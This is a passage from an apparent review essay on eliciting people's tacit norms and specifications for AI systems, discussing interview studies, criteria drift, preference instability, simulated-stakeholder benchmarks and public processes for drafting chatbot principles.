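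These figures show what the method achieved in 2023 with GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. A current model would probably ask better questions, but it might also guess better without asking any, so the benefit of questioning could have grown or shrunk. When Li and colleagues later gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, a newer model, open questions still did significantly better than the other methods for articles but fell behind for email addresses.

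The participants disagreed often enough to make individual predictions worthwhile. The average uncertainty about an answer was 0.77 bits, about that of a 77–23 split. But Li and colleagues scored each person separately and did not examine whether participants shared a standard, so even a perfect prediction of someone's verdicts on stealing bread would describe that person's moral view, not a norm.

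### The address that ended in .edu

One participant who wrote a paragraph about email addresses said that an address should end in .com or .co.uk. Minutes later, the same person accepted user@domain.edu. In formal terms, the stated rule was

Valid(a) → EndsIn(a, ".com") ∨ EndsIn(a, ".co.uk")

and a program that enforced it would turn away every American university.

The participant had probably listed the endings that came to mind and forgotten the rest. If so, the verdict on the .edu address is better evidence of their standard than the rule is. They may instead have meant the two endings as examples, and so described a sound standard badly. Or they may have judged the address carelessly, halfway through a list of 54. Li and colleagues did not ask, but an interviewer could show the participant both answers and let them decide which to change.

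So a stated rule can be wrong even if the person is sincere, knows the subject and has just been asked to be thorough. The example doesn't show how often this happens. Li and colleagues say that some participants' stated preferences differed from their later judgements, and they give this one case to explain why the paragraphs lowered GPT-4's score. They add that random error could also explain the lower score.

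A second example from the study shows how a model can create a contradiction that isn't there. GPT-4 asked a participant whether an email address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, and the participant said no. The participant then accepted user@domain.edu, which has one. GPT-4o had predicted a rejection, and Li and colleagues blame a "noisy" answer. On its most natural reading, however, the answer means that the full stop is optional:

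¬∀a [ Valid(a) → HasStop(a) ]

GPT-4o's prediction would follow only if the participant had meant that a valid address must never have one:

∀a [ Valid(a) → ¬HasStop(a) ]

A care robot could make the same mistake if a user said it needn't knock before bringing lunch and it treated that as a ban on knocking.

### Criteria that change during grading

In the email study, participants saw the new cases after they had stopped writing, so they couldn't revise their rules. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied people who could revise theirs. The paper's tool, EvalGen, helps developers check a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and writes several possible automatic checks for each criterion. The developer then grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match the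 grades.

In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine people who build products with language models each used a tool for evaluating model outputs for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Most worked on a program that picks out well-known people and organisations from tweets and describes each in a sentence. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept discovering their criteria by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift.

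Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of mistake they hadn't expected, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants first required that everything the program extracted be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns.

The second kind of change is more worrying for norms. A participant who adds a criterion has learned something about her own standard, but one who goes from "all" to "most" may just have got used to the program's mistakes. If a care robot interrupts its user every day, she may come to accept interruptions she would have objected to in the first week. So an interviewer should ask whether she now thinks the old standard was wrong or has only stopped expecting the robot to meet it.

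People can also keep grading the same way after their standards have changed. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade they no longer thought it deserved, because they had graded similar outputs badly before. A system that learned from these grades would follow a standard its user no longer held.

Participants also meant different things by the same wording. All of them had a criterion against hashtags, but one did not want the program to extract "Nike" from "#Nike", while another was happy with "Nike" as long as the # sign was gone. EvalGen gave both a check for the # character, which suited only the second. No amount of grading helped the first participant, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading.

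In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with a fully automatic system to measure the effect of having a person choose the criteria. They used descriptions of Amazon products, with their own grades as the standard. EvalGen's four checks caught 73 per cent of the bad descriptions, while the automatic system's nine checks caught 49 per cent. Both systems wrongly rejected 39 per cent of the good ones. On summaries of medical conversations, the two systems did equally well, though EvalGen needed fewer checks.

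The participants were volunteers recruited on Twitter, and they judged someone else's program in a single sitting. Some might have settled on fixed criteria with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the criteria depended on the program's outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this useful. Another said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first, which is sensible advice for any elicitation that can show people realistic cases.

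### The same question on ten days

People also change their answers when they have seen nothing new. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the questions harder to recognise.

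The researchers ran this experiment twice, with 30 people the first time and 82 the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. When the choice was easy, people picked the same patient about 99 per cent of the time. When it was harder, they chose differently from usual in roughly 10 to 18 per cent of answers. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second experiment answered all six repeated questions the same way every time.

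One of the hard choices was between these patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Hours of work a week after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

About 63 per cent of all answers favoured patient A. On average, participants gave their own more frequent answer 86 per cent of the time.

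Such instability limits how accurately any elicited rule can predict a person's answers. If someone chooses patient A 86 per cent of the time, a model that has learned her preference perfectly will still mispredict about 14 per cent of her answers. If each answer is independent of the last, two of her answers will match with probability 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. A test that counts every mismatch as a model error will therefore understate how well the elicitation worked. Repeating a few cases on another day would show how much of the disagreement comes from the person's own inconsistency.

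Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the hard choices in the second experiment, they took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one question. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact and used those weights to score the patients. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between the score difference and stability.

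The participants had to choose one patient even if they thought either choice was acceptable, so their reversals don't necessarily show that their norms were unstable. A person's norm may permit both choices. An interviewer can check this by asking whether the other choice would have been wrong. The experiment gave participants no way to say that both were acceptable, so it cannot show how many of the reversals were changes in what people thought permissible.

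Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared what the models would decide in all possible cases. In the second experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 80 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the type of model, while models of different people agreed on 73 to 78 per cent. Some of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few for a model to determine a person's standard exactly. When the researchers replaced the participants' answers with those of a perfectly consistent set of rules, the models still agreed on only about 89 per cent of cases. The gap between that figure and the 80 to 83 per cent is a better estimate of how much people changed than the total disagreement.

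People also change their verdicts on other moral questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. A care home applying these findings would record an easy verdict once and revisit close calls before turning them into a rule.

### When chosen questions do no better than random ones

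Systems that choose each question to be as informative as possible are especially vulnerable to unstable answers, because they use each answer to decide what to ask next. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this problem by simulation in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Each simulated person was a formula that scored two options on up to 15 weighted features and picked the one with the higher total. The researchers simulated 50 people in each set-up, asked each up to 50 questions, and tested the learned weights on 1,000 new pairs of options.

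They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. In one, the learner asks about the pair of options nearest its current dividing line between yes and no. In the other, a Bayesian method, it asks the question with the highest expected information gain. When the weights were stable, both methods led to faster learning than random questions did.

Keswani and colleagues then changed the weights partway through to simulate a person reconsidering. With five features and an early change, the Bayesian method soon regained its lead. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than random questions for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse. The learner had chosen its earlier questions to refine an estimate that was now wrong, and the old answers continued to affect its choice of new questions. Random questions do not depend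 on an estimate, so a change of mind harms them less.

The methods also lost much of their advantage when the person's reasoning did not fit the learner's formula, which added up the features. Some simulated people used if-then rules, for example treating everyone over 50 alike, or weighed a patient's dependents more heavily if the patient was young. Others relied on facts the learner didn't have, like the user's prayers in the mealtime example. Active learning still helped if the mismatch was small.

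The effect of random error depended on its source. In one version, the person weighs the features the same way every time but makes slips when the totals are close:

choose a over b if w·(a − b) + ε > 0

Here w is the set of weights and ε is a random error. The Bayesian method beat random questions even with large errors. In another version, the person answers each question using a new w drawn from around an average. Active learning then had little or no advantage unless the variation in w was small.

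It therefore matters which version is closer to real people, and the kidney experiments don't settle this. People reversed their answers more often on close calls, but both versions predict that, because a small shift in the weights is also most likely to change an answer when the options are nearly tied. Keswani and colleagues point to the variation in people's estimated weights between sessions, which favours the second version, though some of it comes from estimating the weights with only 60 answers.

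These simulations show that active learning can fail when its assumptions are wrong, but not how often it fails in practice, because no real person took part. A system could check for such failures with little effort by choosing a few of its questions at random and testing whether it predicts the answers correctly. If it doesn't, the person may have changed her mind, or the system may be missing something she cares about.

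### Whether the questioner changes the answer

An interview could also make people easier to predict by changing their views. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing participants who had answered a model's questions with those who had only written a paragraph. They plotted the share of each group that said yes to each new case. The shares were close to equal, and they concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's judgements.

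The comparison rules out a large shift in one direction, but not much more. For stealing bread, it set 91 people against 30. If opinion on a case is evenly divided, the margin of error for the difference between groups of that size is

1.96 × √(0.25/91 + 0.25/30) ≈ 0.21

or 21 percentage points. Changes in opposite directions would also cancel out. If GPT-4's questions made strict participants stricter and lenient ones more lenient, the shares could stay the same while many individuals moved.

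Participants could also look back at their interview while judging the new cases. Li and colleagues told them to ignore the interview if their intuition differed from it, but could not check whether they did. Anyone who tried to match their earlier answers would have made GPT-4's predictions look better without revealing anything more about their standard.

Other experiments have found that wording and suggestions change what people report. In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. A week later, 16 of the 50 students who had read that the cars "smashed into" each other remembered broken glass that was not in the film, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit". That experiment tested memory, but the wording of a question about norms can also suggest an answer, as in "Would it be rude of the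 robot to barge in?"

Suggestions from a language model can affect opinions too. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These participants' texts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey. Kidney choices may also be open to influence. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chan and colleagues in which people's answers varied with the kind of feedback they received and who gave it.

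A system for eliciting norms falls somewhere between Li and colleagues' neutral questions and an assistant that expresses an opinion. Asking only "Should the robot speak in this case?" barely hints at an answer, whereas drafting a rule and asking for approval proposes one. Eight of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study were pleased that GPT-4's suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said that the suggestions cured their writer's block. They may have recognised criteria they already held, or they may have adopted reasonable ones because GPT-4 suggested them. Distinguishing these explanations would require a second group that wrote its own criteria before seeing any suggestions.

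An interviewer that dwells on one subject can also produce a misleading picture of a person, even if every answer is sincere. When Li and colleagues repeated some interviews with Mixtral, an openly available model, it performed about as well as GPT-4 overall but tended to keep returning to the first interest a person mentioned. One participant said they liked post-apocalyptic fiction and, many questions later, asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked whether they had read about how running might help people prepare for emergencies.

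### AI and human interviewers

The best interviewer would recover the most unspoken knowledge while influencing the answers least. Most comparisons of AI and human interviewers come from software requirements work, and they usually measure qualities that are easier to assess. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* asked people to rate follow-up questions for clarity, relevance and informativeness. GPT-4o's questions were rated no better or worse than human ones when it had minimal guidance, and higher when the task was to avoid specific interviewer mistakes. These ratings do not establish what a stakeholder would have revealed in reply.

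Ratings of a question may also depend on who people think came up with it. The design of *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) makes it possible to check this. Participants led an interview alongside a human co-interviewer, who secretly chose some follow-up questions from GPT-4o's suggestions and read them aloud. The participants judged these questions first as the co-interviewer's own, then again after learning that they came from GPT-4o.

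Counting the requirements an interview uncovers is a more direct measure. *LLMREI* (2025) tested two interview chatbots on participants who read a description of a stakeholder and answered in that role for about 30 minutes. The researchers had drawn up a list of requirements from the same description, so they could count how many the chatbot found. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) also used role play, with 43 pairs of interviewers and stakeholders. It compared the range and detail of the requirements obtained by interviewers with AI assistance and by those with only training.

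Role play lets researchers score an interview against a list of needs, which they cannot do with real stakeholders because nobody has listed their unspoken needs. But a participant who has just read that the app must work offline can say so when asked. Such knowledge is relational in Collins's sense, so role play is a poor test of whether an interviewer can help a carer describe a standard she has applied but never put into words.

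Open-ended chat seems to be a weak way for a model to find even unstated requirements. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) cites a test in which six language models often had trouble uncovering them systematically this way, and their early questions were generic. A plausible remedy is to give the model a list of topics to cover or mistakes to avoid, like the one that helped GPT-4o.

A model may also learn more from experts' work than an interviewer learns from the experts. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) draws that conclusion from a study in which novice tutors trained either without extra guidance or with one of several accounts of what good tutors do. One account was a three-step framework that earlier researchers had built from interviews with expert tutors. A language model derived others from tutoring conversations that showed how novices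 and experts had responded.

The design includes two useful controls. One group of novices received guidance that the model wrote without seeing any conversations, which helps separate what the conversations added from the model's existing knowledge of teaching. Another group received guidance that the model drew from the conversations but limited to three steps, like the human framework, so the number of steps could not explain a difference in results between that guidance and the framework. However, the interviews are represented by a single framework, and a better interviewer might have learned more from the same tutors.

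## Experiments in which a model plays the stakeholder

Interviewing people is slow and expensive, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Many researchers therefore test elicitation systems on a simulated respondent, a language model that answers the questions in place of a person. They can run hundreds of interviews and repeat an experiment with one detail changed. They can also specify in advance which preferences the model should express, which gives them a correct answer to score the system against, something they don't have for the norms of a real care home.

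### A developer who has seen the solution

In *Eliciting Specifications*, the interviewer and the respondent are both copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study uses 189 programming tasks, 108 basic and 81 advanced, from the Verina benchmark. Each task describes a small program in ordinary English, and the goal is to specify the program in Lean, not to write it. A specification consists of a precondition, which states what the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which states what the output must satisfy.

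In the baseline condition, a formaliser writes both parts directly from the description. In the other condition, the interviewer first asks up to three or ten questions about decisions that the description leaves open, then writes a fuller description for the formaliser to work from. The simulated developer's instructions contain test cases and the reference solution, including the correct precondition and postcondition. It may answer only the question asked, in at most three sentences, without Lean code or formulas.

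One task concerns the average of two whole numbers, using whole-number division, so that the average of 1 and 0 is 0. Without any questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote the postcondition

a + b − 1 ≤ 2 × result ≤ a + b + 1

For 1 and 0, this accepts the correct answer, 0, but also accepts 1. The interviewer asked whether the developer wanted an inequality or an exact division. The developer chose exact division, and GPT-5.6 then wrote

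result = (a + b) / 2

which accepts only 0.

### Results by formaliser

Under strict scoring, the study's main measure, a specification must pass two tests. Both parts must compile, meaning that Lean accepts them as well formed, and Verina's checks must then confirm that they mean the right thing. A postcondition must reject wrong outputs (soundness) and accept right ones (completeness). The table gives the share of tasks passed without questions and the change in percentage points with questions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

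| Formaliser | Passed without questions | Change with up to 3 questions | Change with up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | +6.3 (0.0 to +12.7) | +6.3 (0.0 to +12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | +4.8 (−0.5 to +10.1) | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | +0.5 (−5.8 to +6.9) | −3.2 (−10.6 to +4.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | −2.6 (−10.1 to +4.8) | −4.2 (−12.2 to +3.7) |

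None of these eight results is conclusive. In the best case, GPT-5.6 with up to three questions, 24 tasks that had failed now passed and 12 that had passed now failed. If questioning made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 15, and testing eight results made finding one more likely. The losses could even more easily be due to chance. With Sonnet 4.6 and up to three questions, 24 tasks improved and 29 got worse.

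The intervals also leave out variation between runs, because each formaliser wrote only one specification per task and condition. A second run could give different totals.

No formaliser passed more tasks when the limit on questions was raised from three to ten, although the interviewer then asked an average of about seven. GPT-5.6 passed 124 tasks under both limits, but with the higher limit it passed four fewer basic tasks and four more advanced ones.

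The researchers ran new interviews for each formaliser, so GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 translated different descriptions. GPT-5.6's apparent advantage in using an interview could therefore come from differences between the descriptions. The researchers also did not test a fixed list of generic questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it mattered that the interviewer chose its own.

### Counting only what compiles

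The study's second measure, compile-conditional scoring, leaves out specifications that do not compile. For Sonnet 4.6, the two measures move in opposite directions.

| Sonnet 4.6 as formaliser | Compiled | Passed | Strict score | Compile-conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 162 | 114 | 114/189 = 60.3% | 114/162 = 70.4% |
| Up to 3 questions | 147 | 109 | 109/189 = 57.7% | 109/147 = 74.1% |
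| Up to 10 questions | 145 | 106 | 106/189 = 56.1% | 106/145 = 73.1% |

The interviews may have produced better descriptions that Sonnet 4.6 had more trouble expressing in valid Lean, but the figures don't establish this, because the compile-conditional score counts a different set of tasks in each condition. If the interviews had only stopped 15 wrong specifications from compiling, the score would still have risen to 114/147, or 77.6 per cent. Six of the eight changes on this measure were positive, but all eight confidence intervals include zero.

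### How more information can make a specification worse

The largest losses were in postconditions. With Sonnet 4.6 as the formaliser and a limit of ten questions, 19 fewer postconditions passed the soundness checks and 15 fewer passed the completeness checks. On the same tasks, six more preconditions passed the completeness checks, so at least some of the developer's answers probably reached the formal version intact.

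A likely reason is that postconditions contain most of the detail. A precondition may be no more than "any input is allowed", whereas a postcondition has to separate the right output from every wrong one. An interview tends to add clauses to the postcondition, and each is another chance for error. If a formaliser translates each clause correctly 95 per cent of the time, it gets two clauses right 90 per cent of the time, but all five clauses of a longer postcondition only 77 per cent.

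Extra detail can also lead a model to replace a good formulation with a weaker one. In one task, GPT-5.6 first defined the output exactly, as a filtered version of the input list. After the interview, it instead wrote clauses about which items belonged in the output and whether they formed a sublist of the input, and these clauses allowed a wrong output. In another task, it introduced helper definitions that did not compile.

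The mealtime rule's open-ended "remind them later" is the same kind of unsound postcondition. If the user explains her mealtimes for another half hour, the formaliser will have more exceptions to translate, and each could introduce another unsound postcondition.

Errors can enter before anything is written in the formal language. In one published transcript, the task concerns the longest string of characters that two lists both start with. The interviewer asked three questions, then wrote a description saying that the developer "had not previously considered" whether to state separately that the answer is unique. Nothing in the transcript supports this. A person could have objected after reading the description, but the simulated developer never sees it.

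In the same transcript, the interviewer asked how many clauses the postcondition should have and what each one was, and the simulated developer listed all five. The answer contained no Lean code, which was banned, but it still revealed the structure of the reference solution. A user of a care robot could not answer an equivalent question about her norms.

The interview may not even have corrected an error in this case. No check had shown the original postcondition to be wrong, but six of Verina's checks were inconclusive, and strict scoring counts an inconclusive check as a failure. The new version passed every check, perhaps only because it was easier to check. The study doesn't estimate how many of its gains were of this kind.

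### Clients with different tastes

Many software requests have no single correct specification. *Turning Intent into Specifications* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecBench, a benchmark built around this problem, with 50 projects and 48 simulated clients who differ in experience, priorities and ways of working. For a cloud storage service, one client might want deleted files kept in a bin for a limited time, while another might be happy to have them erased immediately.

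Each simulated client first answers 80 multiple-choice questions about the design. An agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, then tries to predict the answers. It sees the client's initial request and a summary of past conversations about other projects, and it can ask the client up to five or ten questions. The past conversations can mislead it, because someone who wanted a minimal personal website may want a dashboard full of features at work.

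Claude Code made better predictions in 80 per cent of cases when it could ask ten questions instead of none, compared with 78 per cent for Cursor CLI and 61 per cent for Gemini CLI. These percentages include any improvement, however small. Gemini CLI stopped before using all its questions in 17 per cent of runs, although it was told to do so only if it was confident about all 80 answers. The three agents ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the surrounding software caused the difference. Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already old.

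Wang and colleagues also built their own agent, Buddy, whose predictions improved in 92 per cent of cases. Buddy first gives each design choice to three simulated users. One has a full profile of the client, another has a profile missing a fifth of the details, and the third has no profile. If all three confidently pick the same option, Buddy adopts it. It asks the client only about the other choices.

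In a second task, each agent wrote a specification with the client, and a panel of language models rated it from 1 to 5. Buddy averaged 4.28 and Claude Code 4.24, a tiny difference, but Buddy asked fewer questions.

Buddy's method is risky for eliciting norms because models can agree and still be wrong about a person, just as all four candidate rules for the mealtime robot failed to account for the user's prayers. SpecBench may understate this risk because its clients are also language models, which may make the choices another model would expect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users "remain fundamentally different from real users".

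Another benchmark named *SpecBench* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives agents real design proposals from open-source software projects. According to *RepoMAS* (2026), the agents look for omissions, ambiguities, inconsistencies and mistaken assumptions, and write no code. This benchmark is closer to norms than Wang and colleagues' in one respect, because its standards belong to a community. For example, developers of the programming language Rust are strict about memory safety, while those of React, a toolkit for web pages, put more weight on keeping its interface stable. An agent with only general programming knowledge would miss such differences.

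### Noticing that something is missing

The interviewers in the Lean study were told to look for gaps, but in ordinary use an agent has to notice for itself that its instructions are incomplete. Three benchmarks test this by removing information from tasks that agents could otherwise complete.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of software problems and then play a user who knew the full report. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two pieces of information from instructions for longer tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) planted three to five gaps in each task, including ambiguous and contradictory requirements. The latest HiL-Bench scores come from Scale AI's online leaderboard of the same name, as it stood in early June 2026.

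| Benchmark | Tasks | Best-performing model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | 500 problem reports, complete or shortened | Claude Sonnet 4 | Asked or stayed silent correctly 89% of the time |
| LHAW (Pu and colleagues) | 100 of its 285 altered tasks, those that involve using software tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | Completed 78% when it could ask and 47% when it could not |
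| HiL-Bench (Scale AI) | 300 programming and database tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | Completed 27.7% (± 5.3) when it could ask |

In LHAW and HiL-Bench, a task counts as complete if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The three results measure different things, so comparing them cannot show whether agents have improved. On HiL-Bench, Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6, at 24.3 per cent, is well within the margin of error.

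Whether an agent asks questions depends heavily on its instructions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 only that it could ask questions, it failed to ask any for 44 per cent of the shortened reports. When they told it that asking was critical to success, that fell to 18 per cent, and it asked needless questions on 3 per cent of the complete reports. The same instruction led the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 to ask needless questions on 36 per cent of the complete reports. Qwen 3 Coder, an openly available model, never asked under any of the three instructions tested.

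When the researchers required the models to ask questions, the stronger models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89 per cent as many problems as it did with complete reports. Llama 3.1, an older model, reached only 54 per cent by the same measure. It asked vague questions, such as whether there were "any existing workarounds", and got little information from the replies.

Asking also takes up the user's time. In LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 per cent of its attempts at the tool-use tasks, but gained only about half as much per question as Claude Opus 4.5. Pu and colleagues then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was very busy. With the willing user, it asked more than twice as many questions (266 against 124), but its progress on the tasks improved only about one and a half times as much. Li and colleagues put this trade-off between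 effort and accuracy into a formula.

HiL-Bench measures the trade-off with a score called Ask-F1. Let P be the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap and R the share of the gaps that it asks about. Then

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five gaps has R = 0.8. If only four of its questions are relevant, P = 0.08 and its score is 0.145.

Even the better agents did badly once they had to decide what to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91 per cent of the database tasks when it had full information, and 39 per cent when some was missing and it could ask for it. On the programming tasks, its score fell from 69 to 9 per cent. Trinh and colleagues attribute these drops to poor judgement about when to ask.

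But part of the fall comes from the scoring, since an agent must fill every gap to complete a task. Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks, which have about four each. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in 0.61⁴ ≈ 14 per cent of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36 per cent of the time, which is close to its actual score. All-or-nothing scoring would suit norms badly, because a mealtime rule with one missing exception would still work on most days.

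HiL-Bench also suggests that an interview held before the work begins will miss a great deal. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the description of a database task but no access to the database, it asked about 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it had access. Most of the gaps became visible only after it started work. Shankar and colleagues found that people similarly discovered their criteria while grading. For a care robot, this supports holding further interviews after the first week of lunches.

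Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. It improved on tasks left out of the training, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. But the rewards covered only gaps for which the researchers had recorded an answer, so a model trained this way may learn to avoid questions that a person would have to think about.

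### A respondent with nothing tacit

All these simulated respondents work from written answers, or from written facts that determine the answers. The experiments therefore test whether a system asks about a gap, uses the answer and translates it correctly. Like the role-play interviews, they cannot show whether the system would help people put an unspoken standard into words.

HiL-Bench excludes unsettled standards because each missing detail must have a single, unambiguous answer. One task is to count "quick pit stops" without being given a time limit, and the missing limit is stored in a list of answers. "Occupied" in the mealtime rule is similarly vague, but the robot's user has no stored definition of it. She may have to judge a dozen lunchtimes before anyone, including her, can tell where the boundary is.

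Some benchmarks make the respondent less forthcoming. In *UserBench* (2025), simulated travellers reveal their preferences indirectly and gradually, and even agents that use tools well struggle to work out what the travellers want. *π-Bench* (2026) hides requirements that an agent can infer from earlier sessions and files or discover by asking a targeted question. These are better tests of listening, but the simulated preferences exist before the conversation starts, whereas people may form theirs while answering.

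Simulated respondents may also be too cooperative and consistent, as several of these studies acknowledge. People are less consistent, as the kidney experiments showed. If a stakeholder gives an uncharacteristic answer one time in ten, the chance that seven answers are all typical is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. *Eliciting Specifications* proposes testing this weakness by hiding parts of the reference solution from the simulated developer and adding omissions, doubts and contradictions to its answers.

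A simulated stakeholder that could judge any case but not describe its rule would imitate tacit knowledge more closely. The interviewer would have to infer the rule from verdicts alone, and researchers could still compare the interviewer's draft with the hidden rule. But the setup would not represent people whose standards change as they answer.

The findings about translation carry over best to norms, because translation losses arise after the respondent has answered and so don't depend on whether the knowledge was tacit. The findings about noticing gaps probably carry over too, especially Pu and colleagues' finding in LHAW that replacing a detail with vague words could be harder for agents than deleting it. Agents often made confident wrong guesses when given a phrase such as "the file", whereas a missing detail may be easier to notice. Norms contain many vague phrases like this, including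 "user occupied".

The gains from interviewing real people could be smaller or larger than in these experiments. People would give less precise answers than a developer who has seen the solution, which would make an interview less useful. But the descriptions in the Lean study already contained enough for the formalisers to pass about 60 per cent of the tasks. A care home's written policy may cover much less of what its residents expect, so an interview there could add more.

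A care home also has no reference solution to check a translation against, so the user and her carers would have to judge what each formal clause requires at particular lunchtimes.

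## Public processes that turn many people's answers into written principles

The people concerned with a mealtime robot could meet in one room and argue about how it should behave. A general-purpose chatbot affects too many people for that, and they disagree about matters such as abortion, politics and how frank the chatbot should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that stakeholders should agree on the standards for such a system, which would require somebody to turn many conflicting answers into one text.

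In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview people one at a time, then asked participants which of the resulting values were wiser. They call this moral graph elicitation. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had people propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to rank a chatbot's answers and compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

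| | Moral graph elicitation | Collective Constitutional AI | Public input on the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 Americans | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| Task | Explain what matters in a hard case, then judge which values are wiser | Vote on rules and propose new ones | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, and explain why |
| Who drafted | GPT-4, with the participant's approval | Researchers, by hand | A researcher and a reasoning model, followed by internal review |
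| Result | A graph of 85 values, but no trained model | 75 principles and a model trained on them | Some changes to the Model Spec |

### From an interview to a moral graph

Each participant in Klingefjord and colleagues' study picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

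If a participant replies with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask about a similar choice the participant has made or someone they admire. The aim is to find out what they pay attention to when they choose, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second reflects a value.

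GPT-4 puts the remaining items on a titled "values card", and the participant can ask for changes. Under the card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, ChatGPT should look for signs of genuine curiosity and for chances to guide users towards their passions. GPT-4 also merges cards that seem to express the same value.

Participants then compare cards. Card B is wiser than card A in a context if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A there. This happens when B makes clear what really mattered in A or balances it with something else. GPT-4 writes a story about a person who moves from A to B, and participants say whether that person became wiser. Each participant judges three stories. If most of a story's judges say yes, the graph gains an arrow from A to B, labelled with the context. Participants considered "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" for motivating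 a child.

Finally, PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, scores the cards. In its standard form, the score of card v is

PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(u)/L(u)

where N is the number of cards, the sum covers every card u with an arrow to v, L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is usually 0.85. An arrow from a high-scoring card counts for more. If participants consider B wiser than A and D wiser than B, D therefore benefits from both judgements.

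The whole process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 100 arrows. Only one small group of cards formed a loop, so no card in that group is the wisest.

A values card lists what to consider but doesn't specify which behaviour is acceptable, so it is not yet a norm. The interview also covers only what people attend to, so it can miss the features that, in Polanyi's account, they rely on without attending to them.

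### Votes on rules and rankings of answers

Collective Constitutional AI was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The researchers wrote 21 sample rules and put them on Polis, an online voting platform. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each rule, and add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and rules they thought the model could not follow, such as one about reporting illegal activity.

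Software then sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. For each statement s, Huang and colleagues multiplied the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

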